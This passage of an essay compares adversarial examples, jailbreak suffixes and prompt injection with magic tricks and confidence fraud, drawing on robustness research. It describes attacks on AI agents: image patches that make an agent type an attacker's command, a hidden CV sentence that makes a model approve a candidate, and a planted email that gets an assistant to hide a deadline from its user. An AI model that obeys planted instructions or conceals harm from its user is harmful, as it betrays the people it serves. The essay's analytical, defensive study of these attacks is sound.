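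Their result rules out the strict version, but a looser version could survive. A path can cross many small changes in slope and still climb steadily, and the one-step attack would not work so often if the slope at the starting point were a poor guide. The sum also exaggerates the danger for a classifier with many labels, because one change usually can't line up with every label's weights at once.

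The arithmetic shows that tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't prove that they must in every capable system. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear score, can in principle represent a function that resists small changes. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

A rival explanation does not depend on linearity. Gilmer and colleagues describe a proof, for one artificial dataset with many dimensions, that a classifier with even a small rate of ordinary errors misclassifies some point close to a typical input. In that setting an attacker could reliably find mistakes even when the classifier erred on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. If photographs worked the same way, the mistakes found by small perturbations would be ordinary errors that happen to lie nearby. But when Gilmer and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown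 such a tight link between error rate and nearby errors for real images.

### A problem with exact limits

Researchers can state the problem precisely whatever its cause, because ε fixes what the attacker may do and a wrong label counts as success.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain what this precision makes possible. A defender wants to know the worst damage that any permitted change could do. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but researchers can trap it between two numbers. An attack gives the lower one, because any damage it does is clearly possible. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can do more than a certain amount of harm, gives the upper one:

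damage found by an attack ≤ worst possible damage ≤ damage that a certificate allows.

For example, suppose an attack changes the labels of 40 pictures out of 100, and a certificate proves that 50 others are safe, so the number of vulnerable pictures is between 40 and 50. In practice the gap between these two bounds is often wide, and most certification methods either did not scale to large datasets or needed a lot of computation.

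Exact limits also let researchers check their tests. An attacker with no limit can always beat an image classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence seems to survive an unlimited attack, the test is flawed. Gilmer and colleagues describe a related warning sign, "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one.

Researchers needed these checks because they had often overrated their own defences. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later tests showed to be weaker than first reported. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every entry, listed four proposed defences that left classifiers with less than 2% accuracy under attack.

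Attacks that work through meaning are harder to define precisely. OpenAI's email about a company restructuring was not an altered version of some original, so no ε could limit it. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026), Rando and colleagues argue that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Automated search consistently found worse attacks on image classifiers than people did, but they report that people writing attacks on language models by hand still found ones that automated search missed. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore have been tested only against weak ones. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they regard this as progress on the average case, with hardly any on the worst case.

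Rando and colleagues want each paper to say whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a real danger can be worthwhile even if "harm" is loosely defined, but they argue that scientific understanding needs small formal problems. Their examples are jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length or to a bounded number of changes to a sentence, which the field could have studied but largely avoided.

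Schwinn and colleagues also call for narrower goals, tested on models that other researchers can download to repeat the tests. They suggest measuring one kind of harm at a time. Some benchmarks, for instance, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, which penalises models whose developers never tried to prevent it.

The field may have become harder to measure because it now studies real security problems, an objection that Rando and colleagues discuss. Some precise measurements also don't depend on small changes, since researchers can count leaked files however the attacker persuaded the agent. But without a limit on what the attacker may write, a test can show that a defence failed but can't easily show that one will hold.

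### How robust image classifiers have become

If exact limits help a field make progress, that progress should be visible in image classification. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. RobustBench measures it with a fixed combination of four attacks. A better attack could lower a model's score, so the published figures are upper bounds.

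*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary models that had no special training against attacks. The table gives the most robust model on three of the tests, along with the most accurate ordinary model.

| Test | Limit on each number | Most robust model, original pictures | Same model, attacked pictures | Best ordinary model, original pictures |
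|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Accuracy under small-perturbation attacks has improved a lot. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model on the leaderboard in 2020 classified 94.78% of the original pictures correctly, but 0.00% of the attacked ones. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 classified 44.04% correctly under attack, and the best model in late 2020 reached 65.87%. The current leader, from 2024, is only about 9 points higher after four years. The leaderboard has no newer models, so the slowdown may partly reflect researchers moving on to language models.

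*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which CIFAR-10 robustness rose with larger models and more data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. The limit on perturbation size therefore doesn't guarantee that the original label is still right, so a perfect score isn't a sensible goal.

Even so, after a decade of work on a clearly defined problem, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong. Supporters of this view can fairly take that as a sign of a deep weakness. It is also a reason not to expect too much from exact measurement, since researchers could measure their progress precisely and still not know how to fix the problem.

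### Altered images against AI agents

Text comes in separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, the way they can raise a pixel's value by 8/255. This makes automated search for attacks much harder with text than with images. But language models that read images still receive them as numbers, so an agent that works from screenshots has the same kind of input as the classifier that mislabelled the panda, and it can also click and type.

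*MIP against Agent* (2025) tested altered images on agents that operate a computer. The researchers altered either a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel square in the middle of the desktop background, about a seventh of the screenshot, or a single picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. They let each number change by up to 25/255, a limit they chose to keep the changes imperceptible. Some people may still be able to see the changes, because this limit is more than three times the usual 8/255. The researchers also weakened the change near the corners of the desktop square to make it harder to see. The desktop square contains 3 million numbers, about 20 times as many as the picture in the worked example. If the agent's software shrinks screenshots before the model reads them, the attacker has fewer numbers to work with.

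*AgentHijack* (2026) tested a different version, in which the attacker adds an image block to a page that the agent will look at. In one successful run, the agent saw the page, opened a terminal, entered the attacker's command and then went back to its assigned work, which involved installing a program. In other attempts, the agent took the attacker's action, but the action didn't have the intended effect.

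The control tests in *AgentHijack* matter most here. Harmless image blocks did not trigger the attack, and random patterns did not reliably produce the attacker's text. The working patch succeeded far less often when the researchers moved it from its intended position, whereas a forged message would mean the same thing slightly further down the page. This is good evidence that an attacker can steer a capable agent in a way that has little to do with meaning.

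The same finding makes the patch hard to use, because the attacker has to know where it will appear on the victim's screen. An attacker without access to the agent's model also has to rely on a patch made on another model working on the agent's. An added block is not strictly a small perturbation, since a person can see that something is there. Like the panda picture, though, it comes from a search for a pattern that does damage without containing any message a person would recognise.

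Similar attacks exist for sound. Gilmer and colleagues describe older work that produced noises people could not understand but voice-controlled devices took as commands. Later researchers altered clear recordings to fool a speech-to-text system while keeping them 99% similar to the originals.

### Would a real attacker bother?

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and they found no compelling case. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attackers are given an input and can change it only in ways nobody would notice. Others can change it visibly as long as its content survives, or can make up any input that won't arouse suspicion. Some only have to deliver particular content, and some face no restrictions at all.

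Most real attackers have a lot of freedom, like the pirate who streams a boxing match. Someone who posts compromising photographs to harass a person only needs the person to be recognisable. A spammer can write any email that carries the advertisement, and the author of a computer virus can rewrite the code in any way that keeps it working. A thief trying to get past face recognition on a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera.

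Gilmer and colleagues then went through the examples that researchers had used to justify studying small changes. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. They point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which is more reliable and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras can use a clear spray that overexposes the photograph of the number plate. Fooling only the software would be less useful to them, because a person may review the picture. Similarly, someone who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque may still have to get it past a bank teller. A person impersonating an employee at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to a strange pair of glasses that fools only the camera.

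In an even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong. Defended classifiers are often more vulnerable to it, because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unmodified pictures. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust ImageNet model mislabels about 21% of unmodified pictures, compared with 9% for the best ordinary model.

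Whether the defence is worth having depends on how often attacks happen. Let p be the share of pictures that an attacker has altered, and suppose the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. The defended model is right more often overall when

p × 62.12 > (1 − p) × (91.00 − 78.80),

which means that p has to be above about 16%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 7%. Few services are likely to face attacks of this kind on one picture in six. The sum treats all mistakes as equally bad, however, and one successful attack on a security system could do more harm than thousands of mislabelled holiday photographs.

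### The reply that small changes are a test case

Ian Goodfellow, who had done much to popularise the small perturbation, co-wrote that critique with Gilmer. A month earlier, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) had called the capped-change problem a toy game. He compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient, and said it was not a current, applied security problem.

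He caps the change mainly so that researchers know the correct label for each altered input, not to hide the change from people. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on every possible input, since an attacker might send any of them, but people would have to label each one, which is slow and expensive. A picture that stays close enough to a labelled panda is still a panda, so it needs no new label. On this view, the cap, ε, should be as large as it can be without changing the right answer. Showing that real attackers don't bother to hide their changes is therefore not an objection to the test.

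Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Rando and colleagues call robustness to capped changes necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because an attacker who may do anything may also make small changes. To show that it is not sufficient, Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its cap. When they let an attacker change the background without limit but leave the digit alone, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a randomly angled line across the picture also fooled the classifier, typically within about six tries and without any knowledge of the network. They acknowledge that Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped solutions to the toy problem of capped changes would generalise, but that the best ones seem not to.

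Some lessons from the toy problem are still useful. Rando and colleagues use them to judge a recent proposal to defend language models by looking inside the model for signs that a harmful answer is coming. Researchers once tried to detect altered images in a similar way, and newer attacks defeated their detectors. Early tests suggest that the new defences have the same weakness. Defenders can learn from this history to be suspicious of their own results, but it doesn't protect them against fraud. A classifier's resistance to changes of 8/255 has no obvious bearing on OpenAI's forged email, which an agent could read perfectly and still obey.

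## The view that both exploit the same kind of learned pattern

The forged email and the altered panda may exploit the same kind of learned pattern. A spectator expects a throwing hand to let go of the ball because, in her experience, throwing hands do. A classifier that answers "gibbon" because of a faint pattern in the pixels may also have learned from experience, if that pattern really is more common in photographs of gibbons. Both rely on a sign that usually leads to the right answer, and both go wrong when someone supplies the sign without the thing that normally comes with it. If so, tricks and perturbations differ in degree. The magician and the attacker with a computer differ in which signs they forge and in whether a human onlooker would notice.

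This view depends on small perturbations working through real regularities in the training pictures, rather than through glitches specific to one network. An experiment from 2019 gives the best evidence that they do.

### A training set in which the labels look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are vulnerable because they respond to patterns that help them label new pictures correctly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any signal that raises it, not just the ones people would look for, such as a tail or a pair of ears. Researchers had previously tended to explain adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of values in a picture or by chance quirks of the training data.

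They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. Take a classifier with two labels, and let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if, on average over ordinary pictures,

y·f(x) > 0,

which means that the score tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed each picture in the most damaging way the rules allow:

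average of the smallest y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ > 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that furriness averages 0.8 and a permitted change can lower it by at most 0.1. Furriness is then robust. A faint texture might average 0.3, which helps before an attack, but a permitted change might lower it by 0.9, to −0.6, so that it points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust.

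To test whether classifiers use these patterns, the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier. They then chose a target label for each training picture and altered the picture very slightly until the classifier gave that label. A picture of a cat might now get the label "dog", although a person would still see a cat. They saved each altered picture with its target label, so the labels in the new training set looked wrong to a person. Finally, they trained a new classifier on this set in the usual way and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

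If the alterations were meaningless glitches, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| What the classifier trained on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
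| Altered pictures, target label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the hardest test. A fixed rule might label every cat "dog", so a cat's visible shape predicts "dog" perfectly in the training set. A classifier that learned from shapes would then call real cats dogs and get almost everything wrong. The fresh classifier still scored more than four times as high on CIFAR-10 as guessing would, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns people don't notice.

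In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier were still informative. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was fairly resistant to small perturbations. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary classifier's features instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

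These results are strong, but they don't cover every small perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features and from which a new classifier can't learn to generalise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as apparent blind spots of one particular set of weights. They aren't forged signs, because they don't imitate a sign of anything.

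The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a different doubt in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He accepts that the patterns help with prediction, and notes that research groups who doubted this result ended up replicating and largely extending it. But he asks whether the patterns belong to the world or are artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. Flare is a good clue that there was a bright light near the camera, but nobody at the scene would have seen it. A classifier that relied on flare would have learned something true about photographs without learning anything about the objects in them.

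### How a forged pattern outweighs a cat

The odds rule from the forged-request example also works here, again with invented numbers. Suppose the visible shape in a picture makes "cat" 20 times as likely as "dog". An attacker adds ten faint patterns, each 1.5 times as common in photographs of dogs as in photographs of cats. If the patterns are independent, together they favour "dog" by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The combined odds are then 58 ÷ 20, or about 2.9 to 1 in favour of "dog".

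The faint clues add up, as the terms of the weighted sum did for the panda. They mislead for the same reason as the letterhead on the forged request, because the factor of 1.5 holds for ordinary photographs and not for doctored ones. A person looking at the picture gives the ten patterns almost no weight and answers "cat".

### Do altered pictures sway people?

If the patterns are real regularities, people may have learned some of them too, since they have spent their lives looking at the things in the photographs.

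In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to mislead ten image networks at once, because a change that works on many networks is more likely to work on one the attacker has never examined. They gave some of the networks a first layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, four times the usual limit, and expected people to be able to notice the changes on the screen.

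Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same alteration added upside down. The flipped alteration was just as large but no longer lined up with the picture, and it almost never misled the networks.

People made more mistakes with the real alteration than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, present the same experiment again and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a person choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the targeted label more than half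 the time. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because an alteration that merely spoiled the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

People who could look for as long as they liked generally named the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the networks they used cannot do. They also say that people with unlimited time may be vulnerable to other pictures that these networks cannot help find.

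In the new experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. More than 1,100 people recruited online saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette, and the researchers had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked which copy looked more like a truck.

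On average, people chose the picture that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Their answers about the same two omelettes changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture. At the smallest change, 2 levels out of 255, people followed the alteration on 52% of trials in the omelette experiment, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures followed it on 85.3%.

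The 2023 experiments are good evidence that small perturbations push people in the same direction as networks, but only weakly. A shift from 50 to 52 percent in a forced choice is far less than seeing a truck, and people made relatively few errors when asked directly what a picture showed, even with perturbations of 16 levels. A picture's effect on people was also only loosely related to its effect on the unfamiliar network, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

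Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to subtle statistical properties of natural pictures that affect both people and networks. They compared alterations from two kinds of network with almost equal accuracy. One kind relied somewhat more on shape, and its alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. When asked which picture looked more like the target, people strongly preferred this kind's alterations. We should expect this if people and machines differ only in degree, because a network that weighs visual clues more like people do should produce alterations that work better on people.

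### Guessing the machine's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) looked for an overlap by asking people to predict how a machine would label pictures, rather than by trying to fool them. Many of the pictures were meaningless patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they chose from all 48 possible labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

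The 88% figure, though, is the share of participants who counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of answers that matched. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. A participant who matched it on 2 pictures out of 48 had counted as agreeing. People choosing at random would have scored about 45% by this method. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half the pictures or more.

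Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and outline, so in their own experiments they offered wrong answers that fitted those clues equally well. For example, the network labelled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and participants could choose volcano, lighter, missile or table lamp. Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, compared with 49.8% when the wrong answers were chosen at random. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels despite having 1,000 to choose from.

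They also tried pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People did no better on these. Two networks chosen at random agreed on a picture more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

The critics have the stronger case. Zhou and Firestone show that people can find some clues that a network used, but these are often clues that anyone would notice, like the colour of a bagel. Their result is little evidence about the faint patterns in the relabelled training set. The omelette experiment is better evidence for shared sensitivity, because its changes were small and gave people no obvious basis for guessing. Dujmović and colleagues accept that such effects may exist, but they point out that people's accuracy in the brief-viewing study dropped by less than ten points, while networks got the same pictures wrong with high confidence.

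### A network that watches coin tricks

These experiments all showed people pictures made to fool machines, but Zaghi-Lara and colleagues tested a machine on tricks made to fool people. A professional magician performed short coin tricks without speech, social cues or special equipment. The researchers used DeepLabCut, software that learns to track objects in a video after a person marks their positions in a few frames. When a coin was out of sight, the person marking the frames clicked where she thought it was, so the network learned to track visible coins and to reproduce her guesses about hidden ones.

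Two of the five main tricks misled both the person and the network. In the throwing trick, the magician secretly threw a coin from one hand to the other, and in the dropping trick, he secretly let one fall. In both, a natural-looking movement hid the action and the coin was out of sight for most of the manoeuvre. The person and the network both wrongly located the coin in an empty closed fist.

The other three misled only the person:

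- In the dragging trick, several coins moved in and out of view faster than a spectator could follow. The network processed each frame at its own pace.
- In the placing trick, a fourth coin was in plain view on the table at the crucial moment, but the magician had drawn the spectator's attention elsewhere. The network analysed the whole frame and found the coin.
- In the grasping trick, spectators assumed that each hand had picked up one coin, because the two hands moved symmetrically. The network had not learned to expect symmetry.

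The researchers also asked the magician to do the throwing trick badly, so that the coin visibly flew between his hands. This time the trick misled only the network. The flying coin was edge-on and looked like a rod, but the network had learned to detect a disc, so it still located the coin in the fist.

Zaghi-Lara and colleagues list several limitations. They never trained the network to classify whether it was fooled, so people had to judge that from where it placed the coin. They trained it on frames from the same videos in which it then tracked the coin. When a coin was hidden and the hand was in an unfamiliar position, the network sometimes marked the magician's eyes or jacket buttons as the coin. They also used existing software for a purpose it was not designed for. They say the analogy between adversarial images and tricks "remains to be concretely drawn".

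An even more important limitation is that the network put the coin in the empty fist because a person had trained it to. Its agreement with her shows that a machine can copy a human mistake along with the habit that causes it, which is also how Meincke and colleagues prefer to explain why persuasion works on language models. It doesn't show that a machine that learned about coins and hands on its own would fall for the same trick. The network also didn't take the order of events into account. The researchers point out that it would give the same answers if the video ran backwards, whereas people usually don't see a magic trick when a vanishing coin is played in reverse.

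The three tricks that failed on the network are more informative. The grasping trick supports the idea that a victim must have learned a regularity before anyone can exploit it. The dragging and placing tricks fit that idea less well, because they exploit a limit on how much people can follow at once rather than a pattern people learned because it usually gives the right answer.

### Do nonsense strings misdirect a language model?

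The placing trick resembles something that happens in language models during attacks that rely on automated search. The attacker adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request, and the model complies. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how such strings work inside three small open models, mainly the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

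Each layer of a language model updates the model's representation of every token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention. Just before the model starts its answer, the chat software inserts a few formatting tokens, and the model's representation of these strongly influences how the answer begins. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the gibberish to these tokens, the attack consistently failed.

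They then measured how much each part of the input contributed to the last of these tokens, as a share of everything that attention brought in. The strings contributed more than one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including jailbreaks written by people, while the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. Strings that work on many different requests tended to take a larger share, with a moderate correlation of 0.55.

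Weakening the strongest 1% of these contributions from the user's text lowered the attacks' success rate from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points. Because the intervention made the attacks less successful, the captured attention is probably a cause of their success rather than a side effect.

This resembles the placing trick because the request is in full view but has little influence at the decisive moment. It might also fit Rensink and Kuhn's broad definition of misdirection, which is leading someone away from the real cause of an effect. But "attention" in a language model refers to a weighted sum, so it's easy to read too much into the shared word. A magician draws the eye with things that mean something to the spectator, such as a glance or a joke, and the gibberish has no such meaning for a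 reader. The attention shares must also add up to 1, so some of the fall in the request's share follows from the rise in the string's.

The comparison also fails in a more basic way. A spectator who misses the fourth coin doesn't know that it is there, but a model under a successful attack answers the harmful request, so it must still be using the request's content. The attack stops the model from refusing. A closer human parallel might be a bank clerk who reads a transfer form correctly and fills it in, but forgets to check the signature because of a commotion at the next counter.

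Ben-Tov and colleagues show where the strings act, but not whether they imitate anything useful in ordinary text. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) reports that features from harmless data can act as adversarial features in language models. Neither team trained a new model on relabelled text and tested it on ordinary text, as Ilyas and colleagues did with pictures. Until someone does, the evidence that attacks exploit learned patterns is much weaker for gibberish than for altered photographs.

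### Does a shared cause predict anything new?

Nearly every mistake a learner can make, including a bird flying into a window, could be described as relying on a pattern that usually holds. To be useful, this view should predict something that the other two do not.

For pictures, the idea of learned patterns explains more than the other views. The linear argument shows how far a change can move a score, but it does not explain why a new classifier trained on altered, wrongly labelled pictures would learn to recognise real ones, or why an omelette altered towards "cat" would look slightly more like a cat to people. The view of attacks as confidence tricks does not explain why a change of two brightness levels would work. The idea of learned patterns also explains why attacks carry over from one network to another, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns.

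The view also predicts how attacks will change. Veerabadran and colleagues give several reasons why people resist perturbations better than networks do. People learn from much richer experience, use vision for many purposes and perceive solid objects in space, and their brains send signals backwards as well as forwards. If these are differences of degree, networks with broader training should come to weigh clues more like people do, and the attacks that still work on them should increasingly affect people too. This prediction is consistent with the finding that robustness on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures also fool people. It is also consistent with OpenAI's report that attackers have moved from blunt commands to social engineering as models have improved, although the attackers may have had other reasons.

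The idea is a much worse guide to defence. If tricks and perturbations exploited a single weakness, training a model against one should help it against the other. But the classifier of handwritten digits that resisted capped changes failed when someone drew a line across the picture. Both attacks targeted the same classifier doing the same job, and protection against fraud would require the training to generalise much further. A direct test would be to take two versions of a model that reads both images and text, train only one against altered images, and compare how often each obeys forged messages.

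Even if both attacks use learned patterns, a defender has to know which pattern the victim trusts too much. In a forged request, it is something like a job title or the mention of a compliance department, and an office can adopt a rule that these never count as proof. People looking at the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures can't point to or name the patterns in them, so nobody can write a rule against those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier would need human priors built explicitly into its training, which means changing what the model learns.

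## The view that comparing AI models with deceived people misleads

An office can tell its clerks that a job title never counts as proof. The rule works because a clerk can already distinguish a stranger's letter from her manager's orders. Some critics argue that a language model lacks this ability. They think that calling a model gullible makes a design fault look like poor judgement, and that people who accept the comparison may choose the wrong defences.

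### One stream of text

David C (the National Cyber Security Centre gives only the initial of his surname) made this argument to security professionals in December 2025. He is technical director for platforms research at the centre, which is part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ. His article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns them not to treat prompt injection as a new form of an old attack on databases.

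SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types database code into a box on a web page, such as the one for a name, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database cannot run the text as a command, whatever it contains. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

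Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. In David C's example, a recruiter's program asks a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that instructs the model to approve it, and the model does. Programmers have no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent this, because a language model does not handle instructions and data differently. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to give priority to certain instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and he thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection did.

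David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that misuses its powers at the request of a user who lacks them. For example, a printing program may have permission to write to protected folders. A user without that permission asks it to save his document over a protected file, and it does. Programmers can usually fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably. He advises limiting the damage, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

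Chat software labels each part of the stream as coming from the user, a web page or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put the same passages of web text under each label and trained a simple program to work out a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the program could learn only the traces that the labels left. The researchers then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the program gave an average probability of 85% that a passage in one speaker's style came from that speaker. The figure was still 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the model was identifying the speaker by the style of the text.

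This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Another of their results fits poorly with the view that attacks are confidence tricks. The researchers forged text in the style of a source that the model trusts, and gave either plausible or absurd reasons for complying. The plausible reasons worked 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%. When they kept the argument but removed the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A con artist's story has to make sense to the victim, but in this test it hardly mattered whether the reasons made sense. The attack was still a kind of impersonation, though, and people also accept a manner of speaking as proof of authority, as the fast-food managers did when they obeyed a caller claiming to be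 a police officer.

David C's claim that models make no distinction between instructions and data is right about how they work, but too strong as a description of how they behave. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures in which a single planted instruction succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. Training has evidently given this model a strong habit of ignoring such instructions, but a habit does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

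### Who should fix it

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that prompt injection, like scams on the web, would probably never be fully solved. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, calls the comparison misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a weakness in the architecture of the models. The Decoder argues that OpenAI has to find a technical fix, and that equating the two problems shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

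The charge is only partly fair to the post. OpenAI does tell its users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, to read its requests for confirmation carefully, and to give it narrow tasks. But most of the post is about OpenAI's own work, in particular an automated attacker it built to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

Comparing an agent with an employee does not have to shift the blame either, since we normally expect an employer to protect customers from a clerk's mistakes. But the comparison leaves it unclear who the employer is. Someone who asks ChatGPT to sort her email gives the orders and suffers the loss if an attack succeeds, as an employer would. OpenAI, however, trained the agent and sets the limits on what it may send, which she can do little to change. She therefore has good reason to object when the company describes a successful attack as something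 that happens to everyone.

### Who fails to see the method

In the false toss, the person the magician wants to fool is the one who doesn't see the ball in his palm. A stagehand standing behind the magician might see it.

With the hidden sentence in the CV, these positions are reversed. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, while the model must process the whole hidden sentence to obey it. Fortune (2025) describes the same arrangement on web pages, where an attacker can hide commands in text that people cannot see but an AI system reads. The altered panda is another example of this reversal.

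This affects what help would be useful. A better view would let a spectator see through the false toss. The model already has the best view, and the recruiter, who needs a better one, is not the one the attacker is trying to fool.

This contrast is sharp for magic but not for fraud. A bank customer who moves her savings into a "safe" account has heard every word the caller said and misses only the caller's purpose. The forged email about a company restructuring worked the same way, because anyone could read all of it and only the sender's reason for wanting the data was hidden.

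### Whether the victim notices anything

A magic audience knows that something was hidden from it. Rensink and Kuhn describe research by others in which surprise at a trick made people highly motivated to work out the method. Almost 40% of their correct answers came with a sudden feeling of insight.

A misled model usually gives no such sign. The classifier that mistook the panda for a gibbon was highly confident. With agents, an attack can include hiding the harm from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. In most of the scenarios, attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted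 message tells the assistant to mark an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

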